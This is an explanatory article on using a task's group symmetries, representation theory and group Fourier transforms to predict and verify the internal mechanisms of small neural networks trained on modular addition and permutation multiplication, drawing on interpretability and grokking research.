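# Using a task's known symmetries to predict and verify what a neural network has learned

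## Symmetries, groups and what it means for a network to represent one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody specifies the method that the finished network uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes. For most tasks, researchers have no independent way to know what they should find. A few tasks, however, have an exact symmetry, meaning a change to the input that changes the right answer in a known way. For example, moving either of two clock readings forward by an hour moves their sum forward by an hour. This is true of the task before training starts, so it also holds for the answers of every network that solves the task. With some further assumptions,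 the symmetry also constrains the weights and intermediate values, so researchers can predict what they should find before they look inside the network.

Fixing expectations in advance matters because interpretability methods readily produce explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics picked out emotion-related activity in a dead salmon. The paper includes a small demonstration using 300 sentences from film reviews and BERT, a language model, with random weights. A probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's intermediate values) still predicted whether the sentences were positive or negative with nontrivial accuracy, although the model had learned nothing.

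Networks that solve their task can also be misinterpreted. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that small networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects do it by multiplying matrices. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same setup and arrived at a different mechanism. Both explanations use group theory, the mathematics of symmetry.

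### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set of transformations that one can compose and undo. It meets three standard requirements: composition is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc); one element, the identity, changes nothing; and every element has an inverse that cancels it (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*).

The cyclic group C_6 consists of the six rotations that carry a regular hexagon onto itself. If we number them 0 to 5 by how many sixths of a turn they make, composing two rotations becomes addition modulo 6, so 4 + 5 = 3. The symmetric group S_3 consists of the six reorderings of three objects. These are the identity e, the swaps (1 2), (1 3) and (2 3), and the three-cycles (1 2 3) and (1 3 2). The cycle (1 2 3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and (1 3 2) undoes it.

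C_6 and S_3 both have six elements, but the order of composition matters only in S_3. Groups like C_6, where it doesn't matter, are called abelian. If ab means "first b, then a", then in S_3 (1 3)(1 2) = (1 2 3), whereas (1 2)(1 3) = (1 3 2).

A subgroup is a subset that forms a group by itself, such as {0, 3} in C_6. Adding 1 to both members gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These three sets are the cosets of the subgroup, and they divide the group into equal parts. In S_3, let H be {e, (1 2)}, the reorderings that leave object 3 where it is. Multiplying H on the left can give a different coset from multiplying it on the right. The left coset (1 3)H is {(1 3), (1 2 3)}, whose members both send object 3 to position 1. The right coset H(1 3) is {(1 3), (1 3 2)}, whose members both send object 1 to position 3. Left cosets of H group reorderings by where object 3 goes, and right cosets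 group them by which object arrives in position 3.

A function f is equivariant under a group if transforming its input transforms its output to match, f(g·x) = g·f(x). Addition modulo 6 is equivariant in each input. For example, 2 + 3 = 5, and changing the 2 to a 3 adds 1 to the sum, which wraps around to 0. A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, as when one input to the sum goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) mentions a more practical case, point clouds, which are lists of points in space whose order carries no information. A function that classifies point clouds should therefore be invariant under every reordering of the list.

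### Writing a group as matrices

Networks compute with vectors and matrices, and representation theory connects those to groups. A representation ρ assigns to each element g an invertible matrix ρ(g) in such a way that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). For the cyclic group C_n, rotations of the plane will do:

$$\rho_k(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi kx/n) & -\sin(2\pi kx/n)\\ \sin(2\pi kx/n) & \cos(2\pi kx/n)\end{pmatrix}$$

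The whole number k is a frequency. In C_6 with k = 1, each step rotates the plane by 60 degrees and all six matrices differ, so the representation is faithful. With k = 2, each step rotates it by 120 degrees. Elements 0 and 3 then share a matrix, so the representation is not faithful.

Some representations are built from smaller ones. S_3 acts on vectors of three numbers by shuffling the entries, which gives six 3×3 matrices. All six leave any vector of the form (x, x, x) alone. That line splits off as a 1×1 block, and what remains is the plane of vectors whose entries add up to zero. On this plane S_3 acts like the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, and no further splitting is possible. A representation that cannot split is irreducible, or an irrep for short. In a suitable basis the matrices of this one, the standard irrep, are:

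$$e:\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad (1\,2):\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad (2\,3):\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

$$(1\,3):\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad (1\,2\,3):\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad (1\,3\,2):\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

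The swaps are reflections and the three-cycles are rotations by a third of a turn. *Generalizing and Unifying Gray-box Combinatorial Optimization Operators* (Chicano, Whitley and colleagues, 2024) gives the same six matrices but exchanges those for the two three-cycles, which is correct when permutations are composed from left to right. Code that mixes the two conventions fails the test ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so that test is worth running first.

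S_3 has two other irreps, both with 1×1 matrices. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends the identity and the three-cycles to 1 and the swaps to −1. The squared dimensions of the three irreps add up to the size of the group, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. *Group-theoretic Methods for Bounding the Exponent of Matrix Multiplication* (2007) also checks this.

Chughtai and colleagues point out that the rule does not apply to the cyclic groups C_n over the real numbers. For example, the real irreps of C_6 are the trivial irrep, a sign irrep that alternates between 1 and −1, and the 2-dimensional rotations with k = 1 and k = 2. The squares of their dimensions add up to 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, but the group's order is 6. Over the complex numbers, each rotation by an angle θ splits into two 1×1 pieces, e^{iθ} and e^{−iθ}, so there are six irreps of dimension 1 and the squares add up to 6. Since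 networks have real weights, one "frequency" in a network trained on modular addition usually means a cosine and a sine together.

The character of an irrep, written χ, is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. For the rotations of C_n it is 2cos(2πkx/n), so with k = 1 the six elements of C_6 have characters 2, 1, −1, −2, −1 and 1. For S_3 the characters are:

| Irrep of S_3 | Identity | Each swap | Each three-cycle |
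|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The character of a real irrep never exceeds the irrep's dimension, and equals it only where the matrix is the identity. The character at abc⁻¹ can therefore be used to score a candidate answer c, because c equals ab exactly when abc⁻¹ is the identity element.

### The Fourier transform on a group

The ordinary discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of n numbers as a sum of waves. Dufour and Buchleitner (2024), in *Fourier analysis of many-body transition amplitudes and states*, explain why waves are the right ingredients: shifting a complex wave along the list only multiplies it by a constant. When the transformations do not commute, no basis has this property for all of them at once. The best one can do is a basis in which the group acts in the smallest possible blocks, and those blocks are the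 irreps. The group Fourier transform of a function f at an irrep ρ is then a matrix, and a second formula recovers f:

$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_{g} f(g)\,\rho(g),\qquad f(g)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat f(\rho)\,\rho(g)^{-1}\big)$$

Here |G| is the number of elements in the group and d_ρ is the dimension of the irrep. The basis functions are the entries of the irreps' matrices. This explains the squared-dimension rule: a function on the six elements of S_3 needs six basis functions, and the matrices of its irreps have 1 + 1 + 4 entries.

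A short example on C_6 is the function that equals 1 on the subgroup {0, 3} and 0 elsewhere. Using the complex irreps, its transform at frequency k is 1 + (−1)^k, which is 2 for k = 0, 2 and 4 and zero for odd k. Putting the pieces back together gives

$$f(x)=\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cos(2\pi x/3),$$

which is 1 at x = 0 and x = 3, and 0 at the other four points.

Now take the counterpart on S_3, the function that equals 1 on H = {e, (1 2)} and 0 elsewhere. At the trivial irrep the transform is 1 + 1 = 2. At the sign irrep it is 1 − 1 = 0. At the standard irrep it is the sum of the first two matrices listed above, which has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The inverse formula gives

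$$f(g)=\tfrac13+\tfrac23\,\rho(g)_{11},$$

where ρ(g)₁₁ is the top left entry of the standard irrep's matrix. That entry is 1 for e and (1 2) and −1/2 for the other four, so the function comes out right. A matrix entry has taken the place of the cosine.

The zero at the sign irrep was predictable without any computation. Each left coset of H pairs an even reordering with an odd one, so if a function is constant on those cosets, its values cancel when multiplied by the sign and summed. Dufour and Buchleitner prove the general result that a function's symmetry rules out particular Fourier components in advance. Apart from its constant part, the function in this example lies entirely in one irrep, and it is also constant on cosets. Both descriptions fit the same six numbers, so an interpretability measurement that supports one may support the other equally well.

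How clearly a Fourier transform shows a network's structure depends on the choice of group. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a network trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses of this task used the Fourier transform for addition and found a dense, apparently uninterpretable spectrum. The nonzero remainders form a different group under multiplication, and under that group's transform the network's input weights were sparse and its neurons fell into clean clusters by frequency. Modulo 7, for example, the nonzero remainders are all powers of 3, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents, and the group is C_6 with its elements in an unfamiliar order.

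### The standard network

Most experiments on group tasks use the same small design. The input is an ordered pair (a, b) of group elements, and the correct output is ab. Each element enters as a one-hot vector, a list with one slot per group element that holds a 1 in that element's slot and 0 elsewhere. Two weight matrices, called embeddings, turn these vectors into new lists of numbers, one for the left input and one for the right. A hidden layer of neurons takes weighted sums of these numbers, called pre-activations, and applies the function ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. The results are called activations. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the activations into logits, one raw score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the element with the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues trained a version on S_5, which has 120 elements,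 using 256-dimensional embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 neurons.

The map from the embeddings to the hidden layer's inputs is linear, so one can multiply the embedding matrices by the hidden layer's weights. Three functions on the group then describe each neuron i: l_i for the left input, r_i for the right input and u_i for the output.

$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_i u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(a)+r_i(b)\big)$$

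This is why group theory applies to the weights. For S_3, a neuron is three lists of six numbers, and each list has a group Fourier transform. He et al. treat their weights the same way, but replace ReLU with squaring to make the proofs tractable. They cite earlier work in which the learned features were much the same with either activation.

A neuron that Stander and colleagues describe shows the arithmetic. Its left function is sgn(a), the value of the sign irrep, and its right function is −sgn(b). The sum is 2 when a is even and b is odd, −2 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise. ReLU removes the −2, so the neuron is active only for an even a with an odd b, and then the product must be odd. One such neuron misses half of the odd products. Four of them, covering all the combinations of signs, are enough. Writing s and t for the two signs,

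ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st,

and st is the sign of the product ab. Chughtai and colleagues found neurons of this kind too, and on the sign irrep the two teams agree that the network really does multiply.

For S_5, the networks trained on 40 percent of the multiplication table's 14,400 entries for 250,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights towards smaller values, was applied throughout. Under these conditions the networks grok, meaning that accuracy on unseen pairs jumps long after the network has fitted the training pairs. In the main run of Chughtai and colleagues, memorisation took about 2,000 epochs, but the error on unseen pairs fell sharply only between epochs 87,000 and 120,000. The structure that solved the task formed gradually between memorisation and this drop.

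Something that appears before the jump may be neither its cause nor an early warning of it. In all 179 runs where grokking occurred in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026), the network memorised its training pairs first, and memorisation preceded the jump by longer, on average, than any of the signals of internal organisation under study. Sivasankar also withdrew the causal and predictive claims of an earlier version of the paper.

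### Two meanings of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" usually means the activations that a network produces for an input, rather than a map from a group to matrices. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out that a table of activations is data, so it obeys no rule like ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Using "irrep" for the mathematical object and "activations" or "embedding" for the machine-learning one avoids most of the confusion.

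A network can represent a group in both senses at once. If it stores the entries of ρ(a) for every element a, then replacing a with ga multiplies what it stores by ρ(g), so the symmetry of the task acts on the activations through the matrices of the irrep. Trained networks vary in whether they do this. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) reports an embedding for modular addition that consists of three faithful representations. No linear map from a faithful representation fitted another learned embedding, and the best attempt left the same error, 0.56, from each of 100 random starting points.

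Claims of this kind also need to state which differences are only changes of description. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point for network features in general. In the standard network, for example, if we multiply all the left embedding vectors by any invertible matrix and multiply the part of the next layer that reads them by the inverse, every output stays the same. A single coordinate of the embedding therefore means nothing by itself. The functions l_i and r_i are unchanged, which is a good reason to study them instead.

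Finding an irrep in a network's embedding proves little. With 256 dimensions and 120 group elements, random embedding vectors are linearly independent with probability one, so some linear map can recover the entries of any irrep even from an untrained embedding. Training changes how much of the embedding each irrep accounts for. Chughtai and colleagues note that at random initialisation, an irrep of dimension d accounts for about d²/|G| of the embedding. For the 4×4 standard irrep of S_5 that is 16/120, or 13 percent, and for the sign irrep it is under 1 percent. In their main trained network, these two irreps accounted for almost all of the embedding, which had rank 17 (16 + 1) out of a possible 120. Networks trained from other random seeds used other irreps, so although group theory supplied the list of candidates, the researchers had to inspect each network to learn which ones it used.

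## Working out which symmetries a task has

Addition modulo a prime p amounts to a list of p² correct triples (a, b, c), where c = a + b. A symmetry of the task is a reversible change to the triples that turns every correct one into another correct one. Three kinds are easy to find:

- Shifts: (a, b, c) → (a + s, b + t, c + s + t), for any s and t.
- The swap: (a, b, c) → (b, a, c).
- Multiplication by any nonzero u: (a, b, c) → (ua, ub, uc).

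There are p choices for s, p for t and p − 1 for u, with or without the swap, which gives 2p²(p − 1) combinations. For p = 113, that is 2,860,256.

Apart from the swap, each of these transformations gives a new value of a that doesn't depend on b, and a new value of b that doesn't depend on a. The list is complete for transformations that meet this condition. Clavier (2012) proves the general result for finite commutative groups in *About the autotopisms of abelian groups*, and the argument is short. Suppose a transformation replaces a by α(a), b by β(b) and c by γ(c), so that α(a) + β(b) = γ(a + b) for all a and b. Setting b = 0 gives α(a) = γ(a) − β(0), and setting a = 0 gives β(b) = γ(b) − α(0). Substituting both back shows that the function h(x) = γ(x) − α(0) − β(0) satisfies h(a) + h(b) = h(a + b). Modulo p, the value h(1) determines such a function, so h is multiplication by some u,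 and α(0) and β(0) are the two shifts.

Without the condition, the exercise would be pointless. For each answer c, p pairs add up to c, and any reshuffling of those pairs preserves the answer. This allows (p!)^p more "symmetries", but nobody could write them down without already having the addition table. Another way to get more symmetries is to let the answer swap places with an input, as when 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 5 − 3 = 2. *The geometry of diagonal groups* (2020) shows that the table of any group with n elements then has at least 6n² symmetries. But a network receives a and b and has to produce c, so these extra symmetries don't describe changes to its input.

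### Why the symmetry cannot pick a frequency

Networks trained on modular addition tend to build waves such as cos(2πkx/p), often with only a few of the possible frequencies k. The shifts can't explain which ones, because a shift changes a wave's phase and leaves its frequency alone, a fact that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a lemma. Multiplication by u does change the frequency:

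$$\cos\big(2\pi k(ux)/p\big)=\cos\big(2\pi (uk)x/p\big)$$

Since p is prime, any nonzero frequency can be multiplied by some u to give any other nonzero frequency modulo p. For example, when p = 113, u = 77 takes 3 to 5, because 77 × 3 = 231 = 2 × 113 + 5.

Relabelling the inputs and outputs in this way turns a network that solves the task with frequency 3 into one that uses frequency 5. With one-hot inputs, the relabelling only reorders the entries of each neuron's three weight functions, so the new network has the same accuracy on the full table and the same total weight. The task alone therefore gives no reason to expect one frequency over the other. Which one a network learns must depend on something less symmetric, such as the random starting weights.

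The symmetry does predict how often each frequency should appear across many neurons or many runs. If the modulus is prime, the network trains on the complete table, and its starting weights favour no element, all nonzero frequencies should appear equally often. The prediction is weaker for a modulus that isn't prime. *Algebraic Graph Theory* (2026) lists the eight reversible multipliers modulo 15, which are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. None of them can turn frequency 3 or 5 into frequency 1, because they preserve any factor that a frequency shares with 15. The frequencies therefore fall into three families: the eight that share no factor with 15, then 3, 6, 9 and 12, then 5 and 10. Symmetry predicts equal use within each family but doesn't predict the balance between families. He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on the complete table modulo 15 and found nearly equal use of all the frequencies.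 Their proof of this also assumes that the starting weights are drawn uniformly from a sphere.

The task's symmetries also explain why modular multiplication looks dense under the Fourier transform for addition. For multiplication modulo p, the shifts are (a, b, c) → (sa, tb, stc), with s and t nonzero. These shifts move the nonzero additive frequencies among themselves, so we shouldn't expect a method built on them to favour a few. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all the additive frequencies equally. This is roughly what we should expect from a network that works with waves in the exponents, because a classical result on Gauss sums shows that a complex wave of that kind has the same magnitude, √p, at every nonzero additive frequency.

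*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tests the switch to exponents on multiplication, with addition as a control. For multiplication modulo 97, the switch made the signal up to 5.9 times more concentrated on one frequency. For addition, it cut the concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its former value, so the new basis doesn't increase concentration for every task.

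### When order matters

A non-commutative group has three separate shifts:

- Left: (a, b, c) → (ga, b, gc).
- Right: (a, b, c) → (a, bh, ch).
- Middle: (a, b, c) → (ak⁻¹, kb, c).

The middle shift moves a factor from one input to the other and leaves the product unchanged. In S_3, take a = (1 3), b = (1 2) and k = (1 2). The product ab is (1 2 3). After the shift, the inputs are (1 3)(1 2) = (1 2 3) and (1 2)(1 2) = e, and their product is still (1 2 3). In modular addition, the middle shift is just an ordinary shift with s = −t.

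Swapping a and b and inverting all three elements is a symmetry here, because (b⁻¹, a⁻¹, c⁻¹) is a correct triple whenever (a, b, c) is. Swapping a and b alone is not a symmetry, because ab and ba can differ.

Clavier also gives the number of symmetries for these groups. Excluding the swap, there are |G|² symmetries for each automorphism (a relabelling of the group that preserves its multiplication). S_5 has 120 elements and 120 automorphisms, so it has 120² × 120 = 1,728,000 symmetries, all of which are combinations of the three shifts.

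The middle shift is easy to overlook, but checking it can distinguish networks that agree on every answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that networks trained on group multiplication are approximately bi-equivariant, although their architecture doesn't require it. In the paper's account, the logit for a candidate answer c depends only on the element a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The left and right shifts leave this element unchanged, but a middle shift by k turns it into k(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)k⁻¹.

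A middle shift doesn't change the element for the correct answer, which is the identity, but it may change the element for a wrong answer, and so the logit may change too. If a network's logits come from a character, however, they can't change, because a matrix and its conjugate have the same trace. Comparing the logits of wrong answers before and after a middle shift can therefore distinguish these two possibilities.

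### Five things called symmetry

The literature uses the word for at least five different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Symmetry of | What stays the same | What it can predict | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | The rule connecting inputs to correct answers | How the answers of every correct network change with the input | The weights, or the logits of wrong answers |
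| The training data | The set of examples | Which solutions are equally likely, if the encoding, architecture and starting weights share the symmetry | Whether the network will be right on unseen inputs |
| The input encoding | Distances and angles between input vectors | Which relabellings make no difference at the start of training | Which rule the network will learn |
| The architecture | A property of the output, whatever the weights | A property of every function the network can compute | Whether the task needs that property |
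| The parameters | The function, when the weights change | Which differences between two sets of weights are meaningless | Anything specific to the task |

A task can have a symmetry that its training data lack. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a two-layer network on 80 percent of the pairs for modular addition. If those pairs were chosen at random, a typical shift moves about a fifth of them out of the training set. The network nevertheless reached perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs. Data can also have an approximate symmetry that no exact rule imposes, as word statistics sometimes do.

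Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, point out that an invariance of the task need not hold for every model's predictions. For example, it may not hold for a network that has only memorised its training pairs.

The encoding can distinguish between frequencies that are interchangeable in the task. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) represent each group element by a shifted copy of one fixed vector. One-hot encoding is the special case where that vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Shifts still only rearrange the coordinates, but for most choices of vector, multiplication by u no longer does. They prove that two-layer networks with vanishingly small starting weights learn one irrep at a time, in an order that depends on the vector's Fourier transform.

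If both inputs share one embedding and the same hidden weights, exchanging them can never change the network's output. This suits addition but not multiplication in S_5, where order usually matters. Of the 14,400 ordered pairs in S_5, only 840 commute. On the other 13,560, the network must give ab and ba the same answer, so it can be right on at most half of them. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 7,620 out of 14,400, or 53 percent. He and colleagues use two separate embeddings for this reason.

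Parameter symmetries hold for any task, even in a network that has learned nothing. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the common ones. Reordering the hidden neurons, together with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, and 128 neurons can be reordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways. With ReLU, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the function unchanged. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes how to search for such transformations automatically by learning changes to the weights that leave the loss the same.

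Ersoy and colleagues call these symmetries "architectural" because they follow from the architecture. They also warn that a penalty on large weights can make some of these changes raise the training loss when they would otherwise leave it the same, and that this increase doesn't mean the network has learned a feature of the task.

### Commutativity, associativity and transitivity

Hwang and Park use "symmetry" more loosely. Their "intrinsic symmetries" include commutativity and associativity for arithmetic, transitivity for comparisons (if a < b and b < c, then a < c), and a triangle equality for distances in a graph (if v lies on a shortest path from u to w, the distances from u to v and from v to w add up to the distance from u to w).

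Commutativity is a symmetry of addition because swapping the two inputs leaves the sum unchanged. Associativity is also a symmetry in the strict sense when written as an equivariance. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) treats addition as a function of two inputs, add(y, z). Then (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) becomes add(x + y, z) = x + add(y, z), which means that shifting the first input by x shifts the output by x.

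Transitivity differs from a proper symmetry because it derives one answer from two others instead of reversibly transforming the input. It therefore has no group, and there are no irreps to look for. The same is true of the triangle equality. The tasks that obey these rules do have proper symmetries, though. Exchanging two people reverses the answer to "who is older?", and rotating a ring of nodes preserves all the distances.

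Rules of this kind can still be used as consistency checks. Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions violated them, in 20 runs per task, and found that runs below a certain level of violation reliably reached perfect test accuracy. This link is partly automatic, because a network that is confidently right about everything violates none of the rules. They also found that adding a penalty for violations to the training objective made networks generalise sooner, which is better evidence that the rules matter.

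Commutativity and associativity are too weak to predict what is inside a network. Addition modulo 16 and XOR on four-bit strings both have these properties, and both have 16 elements. But the irreps of modular addition include rotations, whereas those of XOR take only the values 1 and −1, so it is natural to expect a circle in a network trained on modular addition but not in one trained on XOR. Hwang and Park offer a proof that modular addition leads to a closed curve, but it assumes that the numbers sit inside a one-dimensional continuous group, and the circle comes from that assumption.

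### Carrying: one task, many descriptions

Even when the group is certain, there may be several ways to describe it. Addition modulo 100 is C_100, but people write the numbers as pairs of digits and add them like this, with each digit taken modulo 10:

$$(n_2,n_1)+(m_2,m_1)=\big(n_2+m_2+f(n_1,m_1),\;n_1+m_1\big)$$

Here f is the carry, which is 1 if n₁ + m₁ reaches 10 and 0 otherwise. Without it, the digits would never interact, and adding 1 ten times would give 0.

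The usual carry isn't the only one that works. Suppose we relabel every number by subtracting an amount r(n₁) from its tens digit, where r depends only on the last digit and r(0) = 0. The new labels describe the same group, with a new carry rule:

$$f'(n_1,m_1)=f(n_1,m_1)+r(n_1)+r(m_1)-r(n_1+m_1)$$

The 10⁹ choices of r fall into sets of ten that produce the same rule, because r(n) = jn leaves the rule unchanged. Dawes and colleagues calculate that this gives 10⁸ equivalent carry rules for two-digit numbers, or b^(b−2) in base b.

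In base 10, only four of these rules use the same digit for every carry, and that digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 depending on the rule. Multiplying every digit by 3 modulo 10 gives the rule that carries 3, so 7 + 7 = 14 becomes 1 + 1 = 32. This is ordinary addition with the digits renamed. These four rules work for numbers of any length, but many of the others fail beyond two digits because the result depends on which numbers one adds first.

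Dawes and colleagues tested which rules networks can learn in bases 3, 4 and 5. They trained a separate small recurrent network on each rule, using three-digit numbers fed in from right to left. The networks trained on single-value rules were almost perfect on six-digit numbers and still did well on ten-digit ones. Networks also learned a small set of the simpler multiple-value rules well, but learned the remaining rules much less well.

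Across all the rules, the best accuracy on six-digit numbers had a rank correlation of −0.87 with the complexity of the carry table's pattern. Its correlation with how often a rule was associative was 0.89, but that figure is harder to interpret because a rule that isn't associative for longer numbers no longer describes ordinary addition there. Networks given such a rule had a different and messier task, rather than the same task in another notation.

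The single-value rules can be compared more cleanly because they differ only in the names of the digits. With one-hot digits, the rules had no meaningful difference for a network to detect. Dawes and colleagues then gave similar vectors to neighbouring base-5 digits. Networks were faster to learn the rules that carry 1 or 4 when the encoding followed the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the rules that carry 2 or 3 when it followed 0, 2, 4, 1, 3.

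## Deriving what the symmetry says the network should contain

Going from claims about a network's answers to claims about its logits, and from there to claims about its weights, requires assumptions beyond the symmetry. When a prediction fails, one of these assumptions is usually wrong, so it helps to know which ones each prediction needs.

### Schur's lemma

Suppose a group acts on two vector spaces through irreps ρ and σ, and a linear map T respects both actions, so that Tρ(g) = σ(g)T for every g. By Schur's lemma, T must be zero unless ρ and σ are the same irrep up to a change of basis. So a linear map that respects the group can't map one irrep to a different one.

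The proof starts with the vectors that T sends to zero. If Tv = 0, then Tρ(g)v = σ(g)Tv = 0, so these vectors form a subspace that the group maps to itself. An irrep has no such subspace except zero and the whole space, so T either sends every vector to zero or sends only the zero vector to zero. By the same argument, a nonzero T reaches all of σ's space, so it is an invertible change of basis.

If ρ and σ are the same complex irrep, T must multiply every vector by the same number. Real irreps can allow more freedom. For the 2-dimensional real irreps of C_n, T can rotate the plane by any angle as well as scale it, because rotations of a plane commute with each other. Schur's lemma therefore determines a wave's frequency but leaves its phase free.

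For a cyclic group, the lemma comes down to one line of algebra. If a linear layer respects shifts, the weight from input a to output c depends only on c − a. Call it m(c − a), and feed in a wave of frequency k:

$$\sum_a m(c-a)\,e^{2\pi i ka/n}=\Big(\sum_d m(d)\,e^{-2\pi i kd/n}\Big)\,e^{2\pi i kc/n}$$

The same wave comes out, multiplied by a number. On C_6, for example, a layer that replaces each value with the average of its two neighbours multiplies frequencies 0 to 5 by 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½.

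Group composition is not linear. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear map can turn the encodings of two elements into the encoding of their product, provided the encoding is nonzero and averages to zero. But the logits still form a table L(a, b, c), and symmetry shrinks this table. If left and right shifts leave it unchanged, we can shift by a⁻¹ on the left and then by b⁻¹ on the right:

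$$L(a,b,c)=L(e,\,b,\,a^{-1}c)=L(e,\,e,\,a^{-1}cb^{-1})$$

For S_5, this means that 120 numbers determine all 1,728,000 logits. If middle shifts leave the table unchanged too, an element x must have the same number as kxk⁻¹ for every k. By Schur's lemma, any function with this property is a weighted sum of characters, so seven numbers are enough. On C_n the logits become a sum of waves in a + b − c:

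$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_k w_k\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/n+\varphi_k\big)$$

This Fourier prediction covers only the logits, and it already goes beyond the task, which doesn't require the scores of wrong answers to follow the shifts.

### When invariance forces waves into the weights

A layer can commute with every shift without any neuron's weights forming a wave. The identity matrix is an example, since each of its rows is one-hot and so contains all frequencies in equal amounts. By Schur's lemma, such a layer can't turn one frequency into another, but a single neuron can still contain all of them.

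Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, give conditions under which the weights do have to be waves. Their input is a list of numbers with one entry per group element, such as the brightness at six points around a ring. The simplest case is a neuron with complex weights W whose output is |W·x|². Suppose this output stays the same when the ring turns. The argument has three steps:

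1. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. Since the output ignores shifts, W and its shifted copy g·W compute the same function.
2. Two weight vectors of equal length that compute the same function can differ only by a complex factor of magnitude 1. So g·W = ρ(g)W for some number ρ(g).
3. Shifting twice multiplies the factors, so ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). This makes ρ a 1-dimensional irrep, and the entries of W trace out a wave.

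For non-commutative groups, each unit has matrix-valued weights, and the factor in step 2 is a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation. Each unit's weights must also span all matrices of that size, which makes ρ irreducible. If the weights as a whole are also orthonormal up to scale, every irrep appears exactly once and the weights form the group's full Fourier transform, up to a fixed matrix factor in each unit.

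Step 2 is the most demanding. It requires a property that Marchetti and colleagues call "unitary symmetries", and they prove that single neurons have it for many activation functions. For the first layer of a deeper network, their proof assumes that the neurons' weights are mutually orthogonal, the activation is smooth at zero, and later layers give each neuron a different nonzero coefficient near that point.

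The derivation also requires complex weights. If a single real neuron's squared output does not change under shifts, the factor in step 2 can only be 1 or −1, so on C_6 the neuron's weights must be constant or alternate in sign. A real network can still use frequency 1 by adding the squares of a cosine neuron and a sine neuron. But rotating this pair by any angle leaves the function unchanged, so the function determines the plane the two neurons span, not the neurons themselves. Marchetti and colleagues leave the general theory for real weights open.

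They also used the theorem in reverse, to identify an unknown group from trained weights. They trained networks on pairs of signals related by a hidden shift and recovered the correct multiplication tables for C_6, S_3 and C_2 × C_2 × C_2, the group of three-bit strings under XOR. The experiment confirms that the procedure works, but it provides little evidence about ordinary networks, because the training objective explicitly rewarded both invariance and orthonormal weights.

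### Two networks with the same outputs

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a network that composes group elements perfectly without waves. It squares its pre-activations and has two neurons for each pair (a, b). One neuron adds a signal s for a to a signal t for b, and the other subtracts them. The difference between their outputs is (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, which is nonzero only when both inputs match, and it raises the network's score for ab. For S_5 this takes 28,800 neurons.

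The logits are 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, so all three shift symmetries hold exactly. But every weight vector is one-hot up to scale, and its Fourier transform spreads over every irrep. The construction doesn't use the group structure, since it can also memorise a table of random answers.

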